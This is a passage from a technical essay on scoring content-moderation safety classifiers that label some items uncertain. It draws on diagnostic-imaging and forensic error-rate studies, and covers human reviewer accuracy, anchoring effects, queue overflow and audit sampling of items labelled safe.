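Medical researchers disagree about whether worst-case counting corrects a bias or creates one in studies of CT scans used to check for narrowed coronary arteries. Some of the images can't be evaluated, and according to Stahlmann and colleagues, 40% of the studies leave those results out.

Schütz (2013) argues for worst-case counting in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, a doctoral thesis based on a 2012 paper with Schlattmann and Dewey. The three researchers found 120 suitable studies, but only 26 of them, with 2,298 patients, had published enough detail to fill in both a four-cell and a six-cell table. Pooled sensitivity was 98.2% (a miss rate of 1.8%) when unreadable scans were dropped and 92.7% (a miss rate of 7.3%) under worst-case counting. The likelihood ratio of a positive scan, which measures the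 strength of its evidence, fell from 9.1 to 4.4. Schütz concludes that the worst-case figures show more realistically how well the test can perform in a clinic.

Ma and colleagues reply that worst-case counting makes tests look worse than they are. They re-analysed the same 26 studies with the four counting rules, and with a statistical model that treats the unreadable scans as missing data and estimates prevalence together with the two error rates. They published sensitivity and specificity, which convert to error rates by subtraction from 100%:

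| Method | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing-data model | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Decided-only | 2.0% | 12.6% |
| Strict | 1.9% | 24.1% |
| Loose | 8.3% | 11.0% |
| Worst-case | 8.3% | 23.8% |

The model gives almost the same results as decided-only counting. It mainly helps in estimating precision, which depends on prevalence. If unreadable scans are more common among healthy patients, dropping them makes the disease look more common than it is. The effect here was small. Estimated prevalence was 49.3% among patients with readable scans and 47.8% from the model.

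Ma and colleagues also simulated thousands of sets of 30 studies with known sensitivity and specificity. In each class, between 10% and 20% of results were missing. Decided-only counting recovered the true sensitivity and specificity almost perfectly. Worst-case counting underestimated both, by between 11% and 22% of their true values, and in some scenarios its confidence intervals almost never contained the true value.

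In every scenario, the researchers simulated results that went missing at random within each class, which is the assumption that makes decided-only counting correct. The simulations confirm that the method works when this assumption holds, which the algebra already implies, but they can't show that it holds for real scans. Ma and colleagues accept that if it fails, the size and direction of the bias are hard to predict.

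Even for heart scans, dropping unreadable results may make the test look more accurate than it is. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, note that unreadable results are especially common where the vessels contain calcium deposits. A vessel with slightly less calcium might give a readable image that is still easy to get wrong. If so, the test would have made more errors than average on the patients whose scans were unreadable.

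The two sides of the dispute are partly answering different questions. The missing-data model estimates how accurate the scan would be if every image were readable, which helps someone trying to build a better scanner. A hospital deciding whether to buy the present scanner must also decide what to do with patients whose images are unreadable. If it sends them all for the invasive test, it misses 1.9% of the diseased patients and sends 24.1% of the healthy ones for the test needlessly, as the strict row of the table shows. Schütz's preferred figure overstates this hospital's misses about fourfold, and the figure preferred by Ma and colleagues understates its false alarms by about half.

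Worst-case counting has nevertheless caught on in this field. Pavlou and colleagues recommend it to radiologists as a way to avoid overestimating accuracy. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* (2019), a later pooled analysis, used it to estimate how far doctors can trust a positive or a negative scan. This is cautious, but it treats a bound as an estimate. Stahlmann and colleagues sensibly separate the two, saying that worst-case counting can supply lower limits on a test's accuracy but is very likely to be biased as an estimate.

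Dropping uncertain items is harder to justify for safety classifiers than for scans. An image may be unreadable by accident, but a classifier that answers "uncertain" did produce a score, which the operator chose to treat as undecided because it fell between two cut-offs.

### Inconclusive bullets and fingerprints

Forensic scientists have had a similar argument with higher stakes, since a low published error rate can help persuade a court that a method is reliable. A firearms examiner compares two bullets and decides that the same gun fired them (an identification), that different guns did (an elimination), or that the comparison is inconclusive. Researchers estimate error rates by giving examiners pairs of known origin.

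*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) summarises the main positions. Dror and Scurich regard inconclusive answers as potential errors, while Arkes and Koehler argue that an error-rate calculation may ignore them. The published studies often keep inconclusive answers in the denominator but never count them as errors, which in effect counts them as correct. This gives the best-case figures, like the 6% and 1% for classifier A.

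Luby and Kadane used each rule to recalculate the error rates from two large studies, one of 169 fingerprint examiners and one of 173 firearms examiners. They split the firearms examiners into two groups because some never eliminated a pair based on individual characteristics, the marks particular to one gun.

| Examiners | True status of the pair | Inconclusives counted as correct | Inconclusives dropped | Inconclusives counted as errors |
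|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Different source | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Fingerprints | Same source | 7.5% | 14.2% | 55% |
| Bullets, made such eliminations | Different source | 0.8% | 1.8% | 58% |
| Bullets, made such eliminations | Same source | 3.6% | 4.6% | 25% |
| Bullets, made no such eliminations | Different source | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bullets, made no such eliminations | Same source | 0% | 0% | 15% |

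The false-positive rate in the column for dropped inconclusives is 100% because these examiners answered inconclusive for nearly every pair of bullets from different guns, and their few definite answers were all wrong identifications. If the inconclusive answers count as correct, the rate is 0.4%. A classifier that could only block items or send them to review would have the same problem. Every safe item it decided would be a false alarm, so its decided-only false-alarm rate would be 100% even if it blocked just one safe item in 10,000.

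Laboratory policy explains some of these inconclusive answers. The FBI, for instance, does not let its examiners eliminate a pair on individual characteristics unless they have access to a physical gun of the same make and model. The firearms study excluded FBI examiners, but other laboratories may have similar rules. An inconclusive answer given under such a rule reflects the rule as well as the examiner's skill, so it makes sense to keep the examiner's error rate separate from that of the whole process. An examiner who follows the policy hasn't made a mistake, but the process has failed to establish that the bullets came from different guns.

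In *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020) reviewed several firearms studies and found that examiners in some regions answered inconclusive notably more often when the samples came from different sources. In the bullet study that Luby and Kadane analysed, examiners reached no conclusion on 66% of the different-source comparisons and 22% of the same-source ones, so an inconclusive answer was evidence that the bullets came from different guns. Yet Luby and Kadane cite a warning that prosecutors may present such answers as evidence of guilt, which could mislead a jury even if the answers do not raise the laboratory's error rate.

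One compromise is half credit, which counts each uncertain answer as half an error. For classifier A, this gives a miss rate of 15% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same rates you would expect from tossing a coin for every uncertain item. Few systems handle uncertain items that way, so half credit rarely reflects the error rates a system has in use.

Luby and Kadane propose a more careful division. If every examiner finds the same few pairs inconclusive, the difficulty probably lies in the pairs. If a few examiners answer inconclusive to everything while their colleagues reach conclusions, it probably lies in the examiners. They measure how much the rate of inconclusive answers varies between examiners and how much it varies between items, then count this share of the inconclusive answers as failures:

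examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance).

For fingerprints, the share was 6.5% on same-source pairs and 15.5% on different-source pairs. It was much higher for bullets. For firearms examiners who made eliminations, the estimated share on different-source pairs was 87%, using a version of the model that accounted for examiners having seen different items. Their resulting failure rate was 51%, compared with an error rate of 0.8% when inconclusive answers were counted as correct.

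An evaluator could apply this to safety classifiers by running several on the same test set. Items that only one classifier labels uncertain would point to a weakness in that classifier, which would be useful for an engineer to know. But the method wouldn't determine the classifier's error rate in use. That rate also depends on whether users can see posts waiting in the queue, including those that every classifier labels uncertain.

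### Counting items as the system treats them

Shinkins and colleagues give the best general rule, which is that the analysis should match how the test will be used. For a safety classifier, this means finding out what the live system does with items the classifier marks uncertain and scoring them accordingly.

If the platform hides queued posts until someone has reviewed them, strict counting is right for the waiting period. Classifier A then lets through 6% of unsafe posts and holds back 9% of safe ones. If queued posts stay visible, loose counting is right, and the figures are 24% and 1%. In a live chat, a person often has no time to review a reply before the user sees it. The system will in practice either show or block a reply labeled uncertain, and the evaluator should count that label as safe if the reply is shown and unsafe if it is blocked.

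Some systems don't treat all uncertain items the same way. Suppose the operator of A hides the higher-scoring queued posts, which include 60 of the 90 unsafe posts and 200 of the 760 safe ones, and leaves the rest visible. The evaluator counts each hidden post as unsafe and each visible post as safe. The miss rate is then (30 + 30) / 500, or 12%, and the false-alarm rate is (95 + 200) / 9,500, or 3.1%. These rates describe what users experience, although none of the four rules produces them.

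All these rates apply before any review. Once reviewers have worked through the queue, the relevant figure is the end-to-end error rate, which also depends on how often the reviewers are right.

Developers who release a guard model can't know what each operator will do with uncertain items. They can publish the strict and loose results side by side, as the Qwen3Guard Technical Report does, and let each operator choose the pair of error rates that fits. Decided-only rates are still useful to an engineer who wants to know how reliable the automatic labels are. Reports should give these rates with their denominators, as in "30 of the 410 unsafe items that A decided".

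Whichever rule fits, the evaluator should report the bounds beside the result. Luby and Kadane read US Food and Drug Administration guidance on diagnostic tests as equivalent to this, with inconclusive results counted as correct for the lower bound on the error rate and as errors for the upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the share of the relevant class labelled uncertain, which for A is 18 percentage points for misses and 8 for false alarms.

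For a platform that hides queued posts, the result could be reported as "Before review, the system lets through 6% of unsafe posts (bounds 6% to 24%) and holds back 9% of safe posts (bounds 1% to 9%)." The bounds show only how much each rate could change depending on how uncertain answers are counted. A different sample of 500 unsafe posts would give somewhat different counts, so each figure also needs a confidence interval.

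## Adding the human reviewers' decisions

The end-to-end error rates depend on how often reviewers allow unsafe items from the queue and how often they block safe ones, neither of which is in the six-cell table. Both rates fit into a simple formula but are hard to measure, because people do worse on queue items than on ordinary ones and their answers can shift with what the review screen shows them about the classifier.

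### The end-to-end formulas

An unsafe item can get through in two ways. Either the classifier labels it safe, or the classifier labels it uncertain and a reviewer then allows it. Let m be the share of unsafe queue items that reviewers allow, and w the share of safe queue items that they block. With the same letters as before (a, b and c for the unsafe items that the classifier labels unsafe, uncertain and safe, and d, e and f for the safe ones),

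end-to-end miss rate = (c + b × m) / (a + b + c),

end-to-end false-alarm rate = (d + e × w) / (d + e + f).

With perfect reviewers (m and w both zero), classifier A's miss rate stays at 6% and its false-alarm rate at 1%. If the reviewers instead miss 20% of the unsafe items in the queue (18 of 90) and wrongly block 10% of the safe ones (76 of 760), the miss rate rises to (30 + 18) / 500, or 9.6%, and the false-alarm rate to (95 + 76) / 9,500, or 1.8%.

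More than half of the items these reviewers block are safe (76 of 148, with the other 72 unsafe). They wrongly block only one safe item in ten, but those errors add up because A's queue holds more than eight safe items for every unsafe one.

Published scores often assume perfect reviewers. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed a score for the joint accuracy of a toxicity model and its moderators, which counts every comment sent to a moderator as correctly decided. They state this assumption openly, and show that the score equals

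accuracy of the model alone + share reviewed × review efficiency,

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. To allow for fallible reviewers, one can subtract from the review efficiency the share of reviewed comments that the reviewers get wrong. If the two shares are equal, review adds nothing to accuracy. The cost formula that Bachar and colleagues use to decide what to escalate makes the same assumption, since it treats every escalated error as caught. For classifier A, assuming perfect reviewers would hide 94 of the system's 219 errors.

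### When the decided-only rate is right

Rewriting the end-to-end formula shows when A's decided-only miss rate of 7.3% would also be right for the whole system. Call the decided-only miss rate D. Since D = c / (a + c), the number of automatic misses c is (a + c) × D, and so

end-to-end miss rate = [(a + c) × D + b × m] / (a + b + c).

This is an average of D and m, weighted by the number of unsafe items that the classifier and people each decided. If the queue contains any unsafe items, the average equals D only if m does.

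For A, the decided-only miss rate equals the whole system's miss rate only if the reviewers miss 30/410, or 7.3%, of the unsafe items in the queue, which is between six and seven of the 90. If they miss 20%, the system's miss rate is 9.6%, so the decided-only figure of 7.3% is too low. The decided-only figure is too high when the reviewers miss less than 7.3%.

The same algebra applies to false alarms, but the standard is much harder to meet. A's decided-only false-alarm rate is 95/8,740, or 1.1%, so to match that rate, reviewers could wrongly block no more than about eight of the 760 safe items in the queue. The classifier answered uncertain on all of these items, and some of them will look unsafe to a person too.

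### Measuring reviewers on the queue

A moderation team usually has some record of its reviewers' accuracy, but a figure measured on ordinary items can be badly wrong for the items in the queue. For example, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, where the task was to say whether a picture contained an animal. Individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of ordinary pictures. The researchers recruited 198 people online to judge 80 pictures that an AI model had deferred because its score fell between two cut-offs. When they saw no message about the model, these people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

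The fall from 96% to 58% is too large to ignore, though some of it may come from the recruits having less practice than the volunteers. The researchers also picked the 80 pictures so that the model was wrong on exactly half, which made them slightly harder for the model than its deferred pictures in general. If A's reviewers missed 4% of unsafe items in a general test but 40% of those in the queue, the end-to-end miss rate calculated from the general test would be 6.7%, while the real rate would be 13.2%.

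The same items also tend to be difficult for both people and models. When participants in Bondi and colleagues' study did not see the model's prediction, they were right on 66% of the pictures that the model classified correctly but only 51% of those it got wrong.

Reviewers' experience may matter too. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, mostly political or controversial ones, and found that moderators disputed roughly one case in seven. When one human moderator reversed another, the one who made the reversal had on average 51 days more experience. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices, but it could also reflect seniority, since they treat the last decision in each dispute as the right one. Either way, a test of a team's most experienced reviewers may not predict how new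 recruits will do.

An evaluator should therefore draw the test items from the queue, have its regular reviewers judge them in their usual review tool, and record m and w separately. Somebody else has to supply the true labels, because reviewers scored against their own verdicts would always get a perfect score. The sample also needs to be large. Only 10.6% of A's queue is unsafe, so 100 random queue items would contain about 11 unsafe ones. Even if the reviewers judged all 90 unsafe items in the queue and missed 18, the 95% confidence interval for m would be roughly 13% to 29%. That uncertainty alone would put the end-to-end miss rate anywhere from 8.3% to 11.3%.

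### What the review screen tells people

The operator has to choose whether to tell reviewers that the classifier was unsure, and whether to show them which way it leaned. Bondi and colleagues tested both. Each participant saw 20 deferred pictures with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. The note alone raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because people concentrated harder when they expected a difficult picture. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, which averaged 57.8% in the two conditions with a prediction and 60.2% in the two without.

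The explanation is anchoring, in which a suggestion pulls a person's judgement towards it. Compared with seeing no message, seeing only the prediction raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on pictures that the model had right and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures that it had wrong. At those rates, the model would have to be right about 63% of the time for its predictions to help on balance, but it was right on only 58% of the pictures it deferred.

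Text labelling shows a similar pattern. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. On the ten ambiguous phrases, one group saw correct suggestions and got 76% right, another saw wrong suggestions and got 42% right, and a third, whose software abstained, got 69% right. Suggestions on these phrases would have to be right about 79% of the time to be better than abstaining, if people trusted a mixture of good and bad suggestions as much as these groups trusted theirs. About half of those who saw suggestions on the ambiguous phrases said the suggestions had not influenced them, so asking reviewers whether the classifier sways them is a weak check.

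In the extreme case, reviewers would always follow the classifier's lean, and the system would have the same error rates as a classifier forced to choose. For A, that means a miss rate of 12%, however many people work on the queue. Asking the same model to look again can have this effect. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), a language model selecting papers for medical reviews rechecked the 22% it was unsure about and changed none of its decisions.

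Even the bare message that the AI has deferred is not always harmless. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute breathing failure, which can have any combination of three causes. Each clinician treated three patients unaided and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each cause. For one randomly chosen group, the AI withheld the scores that were likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. These are the results for the causes on which the AI was wrong or deferred:

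| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's misleading scores | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought overtreatment back to its normal level, but clinicians still missed many more needed treatments than they did unaided. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference. The patients they assessed unaided always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the rise.

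The conflict with the Serengeti result may arise because the AI left only some of the clinicians' questions blank. Bondi's participants had one question to answer, whereas the clinicians saw scores for some causes and a deferral for others. They may have read the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or given more weight to the causes that had scores. A moderation screen showing "violence: no, nudity: no, hate speech: uncertain" also mixes answers with a deferral. If this layout raised the miss rate of A's reviewers by 11 percentage points, from 20% to 31%, the end-to-end miss rate would rise from 9.6% to 11.6%.

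Detailed findings can change what reviewers report even more. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, had staff check AI-generated video adverts for scenes that showed the product wrongly. Reviewers who could see an AI judge's findings marked 58% of scenes as wrong, compared with 26% for two reviewers who saw the same adverts without the findings. One person who reviewed both ways, two weeks apart, marked 57% with the findings and 19% without. Reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about the product, but only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes labelled without reference to its output. The two sets probably differed in how many scenes were faulty. Because the 58% were not independently labelled, nobody can tell how far the judge helped reviewers notice real faults and how far they just agreed with it.

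Help that directs people to the evidence can work well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court filings against legal requirements, and an assistant that cited the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by 26%. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) proposes asking people about specific features instead of the final verdict. If the model is uncertain whether a skin mark is cancerous, an expert checks for features such as irregular blood vessels, and the model recalculates. A moderator could similarly answer whether a post quotes a slur or aims it at someone. The method assumes that people answer these smaller questions correctly, which an operator would again need to test on the queue.

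On this evidence, hiding the classifier's lean from reviewers is the safer default. It is less clear whether to tell them that the classifier was unsure. An operator can find out by randomly assigning queue items to two versions of the screen, one with that information and one without, and comparing m and w between them.

### What the reviews achieve

A's reviewers look at 850 items to catch 72 unsafe ones, or about 12 reviews per catch. The benefit of that work depends on whether the queued posts were visible or held back while they waited for review.

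| | Before review, queue visible | Before review, queue hidden | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe posts the public can see | 120 (24%) | 30 (6%) | 48 (9.6%) |
| Safe posts the public cannot see | 95 (1%) | 855 (9%) | 171 (1.8%) |

If queued posts stay visible, review takes down 72 unsafe posts and 76 legitimate ones. If the platform hides queued posts, the public never sees those 72, and review mainly releases 684 legitimate posts. It also releases 18 unsafe ones, which raises the miss rate. Violations caught is therefore the wrong measure of reviewers' work when the queue is hidden.

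Hard items take longer to review, so the review rate understates the queue's share of working time. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, had 1,854 people choose which of two invented posts more clearly broke a hate-speech policy. They took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, than when the two differed in offensiveness. Bondi and colleagues estimate that sending only 1% of pictures to people would cut a month's work from 302 hours to about three. They calculated the 302 hours at ten seconds per picture, but they estimate that an easy one takes one second. Checking everything would then take about 33 hours, so the saving is roughly elevenfold rather than a hundredfold.

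A large platform can have too few reviewers for even a modest review rate. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures showing that Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. A review rate of 8.5% would give each reviewer 340,000 posts a month, or less than two seconds of working time per post.

### While an item waits

The end-to-end miss rate counts an unsafe post as caught whether a reviewer removes it after a minute or a week. If queued posts stay visible, much of the harm may be done by then. Let v be the share of its eventual views that a post gets before review. If all unsafe posts would attract equal numbers of views, the share of those views that the system fails to prevent is

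[c + b × (m + (1 − m) × v)] / (a + b + c).

For A, with reviewers who miss 20%, this is 9.6% if review is instant, 15.4% if 40% of the views come before review, and 24% if review comes after everyone has seen the post. Hiding queued posts until they are reviewed avoids this exposure but delays the legitimate ones, and some of these, such as comments on a live football match, have little value by the next morning.

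Since views are so unequal in practice, the order of the queue matters as well as its length. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, simulated a review queue using 540,000 labelled tweets from one day in 2022. Moderators started with the tweets that combined a high hate score with high engagement in the first ten minutes. Even with this ranking, a moderation team of the size Twitter had reported would have been too small to prevent more than 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. The simulation assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use, so the real figure could have been higher.

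### When the queue overflows

If more items arrive than people can review, some will reach a time limit without a human decision, and the system has to do something with them. Suppose A's reviewers can review only 680 of the 850 items, and the other 170, a random fifth of the queue, consist of 18 unsafe items and 152 safe ones.

| What happens to the 170 items | End-to-end miss rate | End-to-end false-alarm rate |
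|---|---|---|
| Reviewers get to them after all | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| The system allows them | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| The system blocks them | 8.9% | 3.2% |

The default can thus move the miss rate by more than three points with no change in the classifier or the reviewers. It tends to matter most during a surge of harmful posts, because the surge lengthens the queue. Hurrying the reviewers is a poor remedy. When one reviewer in the study by Agarwaal and colleagues worked through 60 adverts without AI findings, the median time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes in the first third to 1.5 in the last, and the share of scenes marked wrong fell from 25% to 12%. This is only one person, but it suggests that m can rise during a shift.

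Lykouris and Weng blame part of the problem on fixed cut-offs, which send the same kinds of post to review however many are already waiting. The queue overflows at busy times, and reviewers sit idle at quiet times while the classifier decides posts they could have checked. In their alternative, every post is provisionally left up or taken down, and that decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it. A post joins the review queue only if the expected harm of leaving it to the classifier outweighs the delay it would cause to other posts. They judge that delay by how many similar posts are waiting. In simulations, this method beat rules that ignored congestion, although the model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

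A provisional decision can also stand as the final one for items the reviewers don't have time to check. In the example, A would miss a third of the unsafe queue items if forced to choose, and its end-to-end miss rate would be 10.1%, between the results of allowing and blocking everything left over. The meaning of "uncertain" then changes with the length of the queue, so an evaluator has to record which items a person decided and which the system settled by default.

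## Getting true labels, above all for items nobody reviewed

All the rates so far rely on a true label for each of the 10,000 items. In a test set, someone has supplied those labels in advance. In live use, people review the queue and some of what the classifier blocks, but normally nobody reviews the 8,675 items that classifier A labels safe, which include all 30 of its misses.

### What the logs leave out

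Suppose people check everything in A's queue and everything A blocks, perhaps because users appeal, and always get the label right. The logs then look like this:

| Classifier A's output | Known to be unsafe | Known to be safe | No true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 380 | 95 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 90 | 760 | 0 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 8,675 |

A's miss rate in the logs is 0% (0 of 470), and its false-alarm rate is 11% (95 of 855). The real rates are 6% and 1%. An operator who trusted the logs might adjust A to allow more posts, and the extra misses wouldn't appear in the logs either.

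Medical researchers call this partial verification, and it happens because doctors rarely order an invasive test for a patient whose scan looked normal. Stahlmann and colleagues explain that leaving out the unverified patients makes the miss rate look too low and the false-alarm rate too high. In an example from Pavlou and colleagues, a heart scan called SPECT appeared to miss 2% of patients with coronary artery disease and raise a false alarm for 87% of those without it. After correction, the figures were 35% and 33%.

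Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### Auditing the items labelled safe

The operator can fix this with an audit sample. They draw items at random from those the classifier labelled safe, have people label them, and scale the result up to all the items labelled safe. Lawyers do the same when software sorts documents for a court case, checking a random sample of the documents it discarded. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, a guide from the legal-technology association ACEDS, calls this check an elusion test.

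If an audit of n items finds x unsafe ones, and the classifier labelled N items safe, then

estimated misses = N × x / n.

An audit of 3,000 that finds 10 gives 8,675 × 10 / 3,000, or about 29 misses.

The operator can also sample the other two rows instead of checking them in full. El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, do this for a breast cancer test that can come back positive, suspect or negative. They scale up each row separately. For classifier A, the result might be:

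| Classifier A's output | Items | Audited | Found unsafe | Items each audited item stands for | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 475 | 100 | 80 | 4.75 | 380 |
| Uncertain | 850 | 170 | 18 | 5 | 90 |
| Safe | 8,675 | 3,000 | 10 | 2.89 | 29 |

The estimated miss rate is 29 / 499, or 5.8%. Without the scaling it would be 10 / 108, or 9.3%, because the audit covers a larger share of the safe row than of the other two.

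Scaling up works only if the audited items are a random sample of their row. In the breast cancer study, only 139 of the 771 tumours that tested negative had the definitive tissue examination, and 24 of those (17%) were cancer. The decided-only miss rate was 3.0% when El Chamieh and colleagues counted cancers found by either that examination or later follow-up, and 13.7% when they scaled up the tissue results alone. But doctors also ordered the examination if a physical check or a breast image looked suspicious, so the 139 tumours were more likely than the rest to be cancer. Only one of the 472 negative tumours that had follow-up instead was cancer. The 13.7% is therefore probably too high, while the 3.0% may be too low because follow-up can miss cancers.

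User reports can be similarly misleading. Suppose users report 200 posts that A labelled safe, and 20 of them turn out to be unsafe. Those 20 undercount A's misses, because users don't report every unsafe post. But applying the 10% rate to all 8,675 posts gives 868 misses, nearly 30 times the real number.

### What an audit can rule out

An audit that finds nothing unsafe doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. Let p be the share of items labelled safe that are really unsafe. The chance that one random item is safe is 1 − p, and the chance that all n audited items are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. A cautious operator can take as an upper limit the value of p that would produce a clean audit only 5% of the time:

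(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three. A clean audit of 300 items still allows p to be as high as 1%, which would mean 87 hidden misses among the 8,675 items. The other rows contain 470 unsafe items, so the miss rate would be 87 out of 557, or 16%. Even with A's 30 misses, about 35% of random audits of 300 items would find no misses.

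When an audit does find unsafe items, the same reasoning can be applied in both directions to get an exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval. For 10 unsafe items in 3,000, the upper limit is the value of p at which an audit would find 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the value at which it would find 10 or more only 2.5% of the time. Statistical software gives a lower limit of 0.16% and an upper limit of 0.61%. Multiplying these by 8,675 gives a range of about 14 to 53 misses around the estimate of 29, so the miss rate is somewhere between 3% and 10%.

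(This interval describes how A performs on a continuing stream of similar items. For the number of misses in this batch alone, it narrows to about 17 to 48, because the auditors have already seen a third of the items.)

The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors works badly when an audit finds so few misses. It gives a range of 11 to 47 misses for the same audit, and when an audit finds none, it gives an interval from zero to zero. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the equivalent problem in document searches and found that intervals based on this approximation often fall short of their stated confidence level.

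When reviewers find few missed cases, a single one can change the corrected miss rate a lot. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, invent a cancer screening study in which 400 of 500 people have normal scans, and 40 of those 400 have a biopsy anyway. The corrected miss rate is 43% if five of the 40 have cancer, 23% if two do, 13% if one does, and zero if none do. They also cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases among the women whose results were verified. One missed case would have reduced that to 70%.

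### How many items to audit

The precision of an audit depends on how many unsafe items it finds. Only about one in 289 of the items that A labels safe is unsafe, so a small audit finds too few to give a precise estimate. The intervals below assume that the audit finds the expected number of unsafe items, rounded to a whole number, and that the count of 470 unsafe items in the other rows is exact.

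| Items audited | Unsafe items expected | 95% interval for misses per 10,000 items | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1 to 160 | 0.2% to 25% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 5 to 76 | 1% to 14% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 14 to 53 | 3% to 10% |
| 10,000 | 35 | 21 to 42 | 4% to 8% |

As a rough guide, an audit that finds x unsafe items estimates the number of misses to within a fraction 2/√x of the true number. An estimate within 50% requires finding about 16 unsafe items, which at A's rate means auditing about 4,600 items. An estimate within 25% requires auditing four times as many.

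Auditing 3,000 items estimates the rate about as well for a million items as for 10,000. For 10,000 items, that audit would be excessive, since the whole review queue is only 850. For a million items, A's queue would hold 85,000, so the audit would add only about 3.5% to the number of items people look at.

An operator can also concentrate the audit where misses are more likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that samples content every day, with a higher chance of selection for risky or widely viewed items. To keep such an estimate unbiased, violations found in items that were less likely to be selected must count for more. The system measures the share of views that went to violating content, so each miss counts in proportion to its views.

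For example, suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring items that A labels safe contain 25 of its 30 misses. Auditors could check all 1,000, plus a random 500 of the other 7,675, with each of the 500 representing about 15 items. This would be almost as precise as auditing 3,000 items at random, for half the work. The risk is in the low-scoring items, which include any violations that A confidently mistakes for harmless posts. Even if the 500 contained no misses, the rule of three would still allow as many as 46 among the 7,675.

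### Keeping auditors blind

Auditors should not see the classifier's output. Pavlou and colleagues describe diagnostic review bias, in which doctors who know that a first test was positive look harder for signs of disease in the second. Similarly, an auditor who knows that the classifier labelled a post safe may look less hard for problems.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much a model's suggestions can distort the labels used to score it. Five crowd workers read each of 200 excerpts from community conversations and tagged it for themes such as vaccine hesitancy. A tag counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. The same GPT-4 tags had an average F1 of 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five people chose rose from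 8% without suggestions to as much as 38% with them, so close agreement between annotators doesn't show that they judged independently. Tagging themes is more subjective than much of moderation, and trained auditors may be harder to sway than crowd workers.

If the whole audit comes from the safe row, auditors will soon guess the classifier's output even when it is hidden. Mixing in the 270 items from the other rows makes guessing harder. It also raises the share of unsafe items from one in 300 to one in 30, which may help auditors stay alert.

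Even careful auditors can distort the estimate, because nearly everything they see is safe. If they wrongly call 1% of safe items unsafe, an audit of 3,000 will produce about 30 false finds on top of the 10 real ones, and the estimate will rise from 29 misses to 116. A second auditor therefore needs to label every find, without seeing the first label, as well as a random share of the items the first auditor passed. Rechecking only the finds would remove false ones without adding any violations the first auditor overlooked.

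A second opinion doesn't help if both auditors lack the same knowledge. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024, whose safety is unclear to anyone who doesn't know the new term. Explaining the terms raised the F1 of AI judges by 0.06 on average. Human auditors need such explanations too. If neither the auditors nor the classifier knows a code word, both will label the same harmful posts safe, and even a random audit will not count those misses.

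### Why the reviewer's verdict is not the true label

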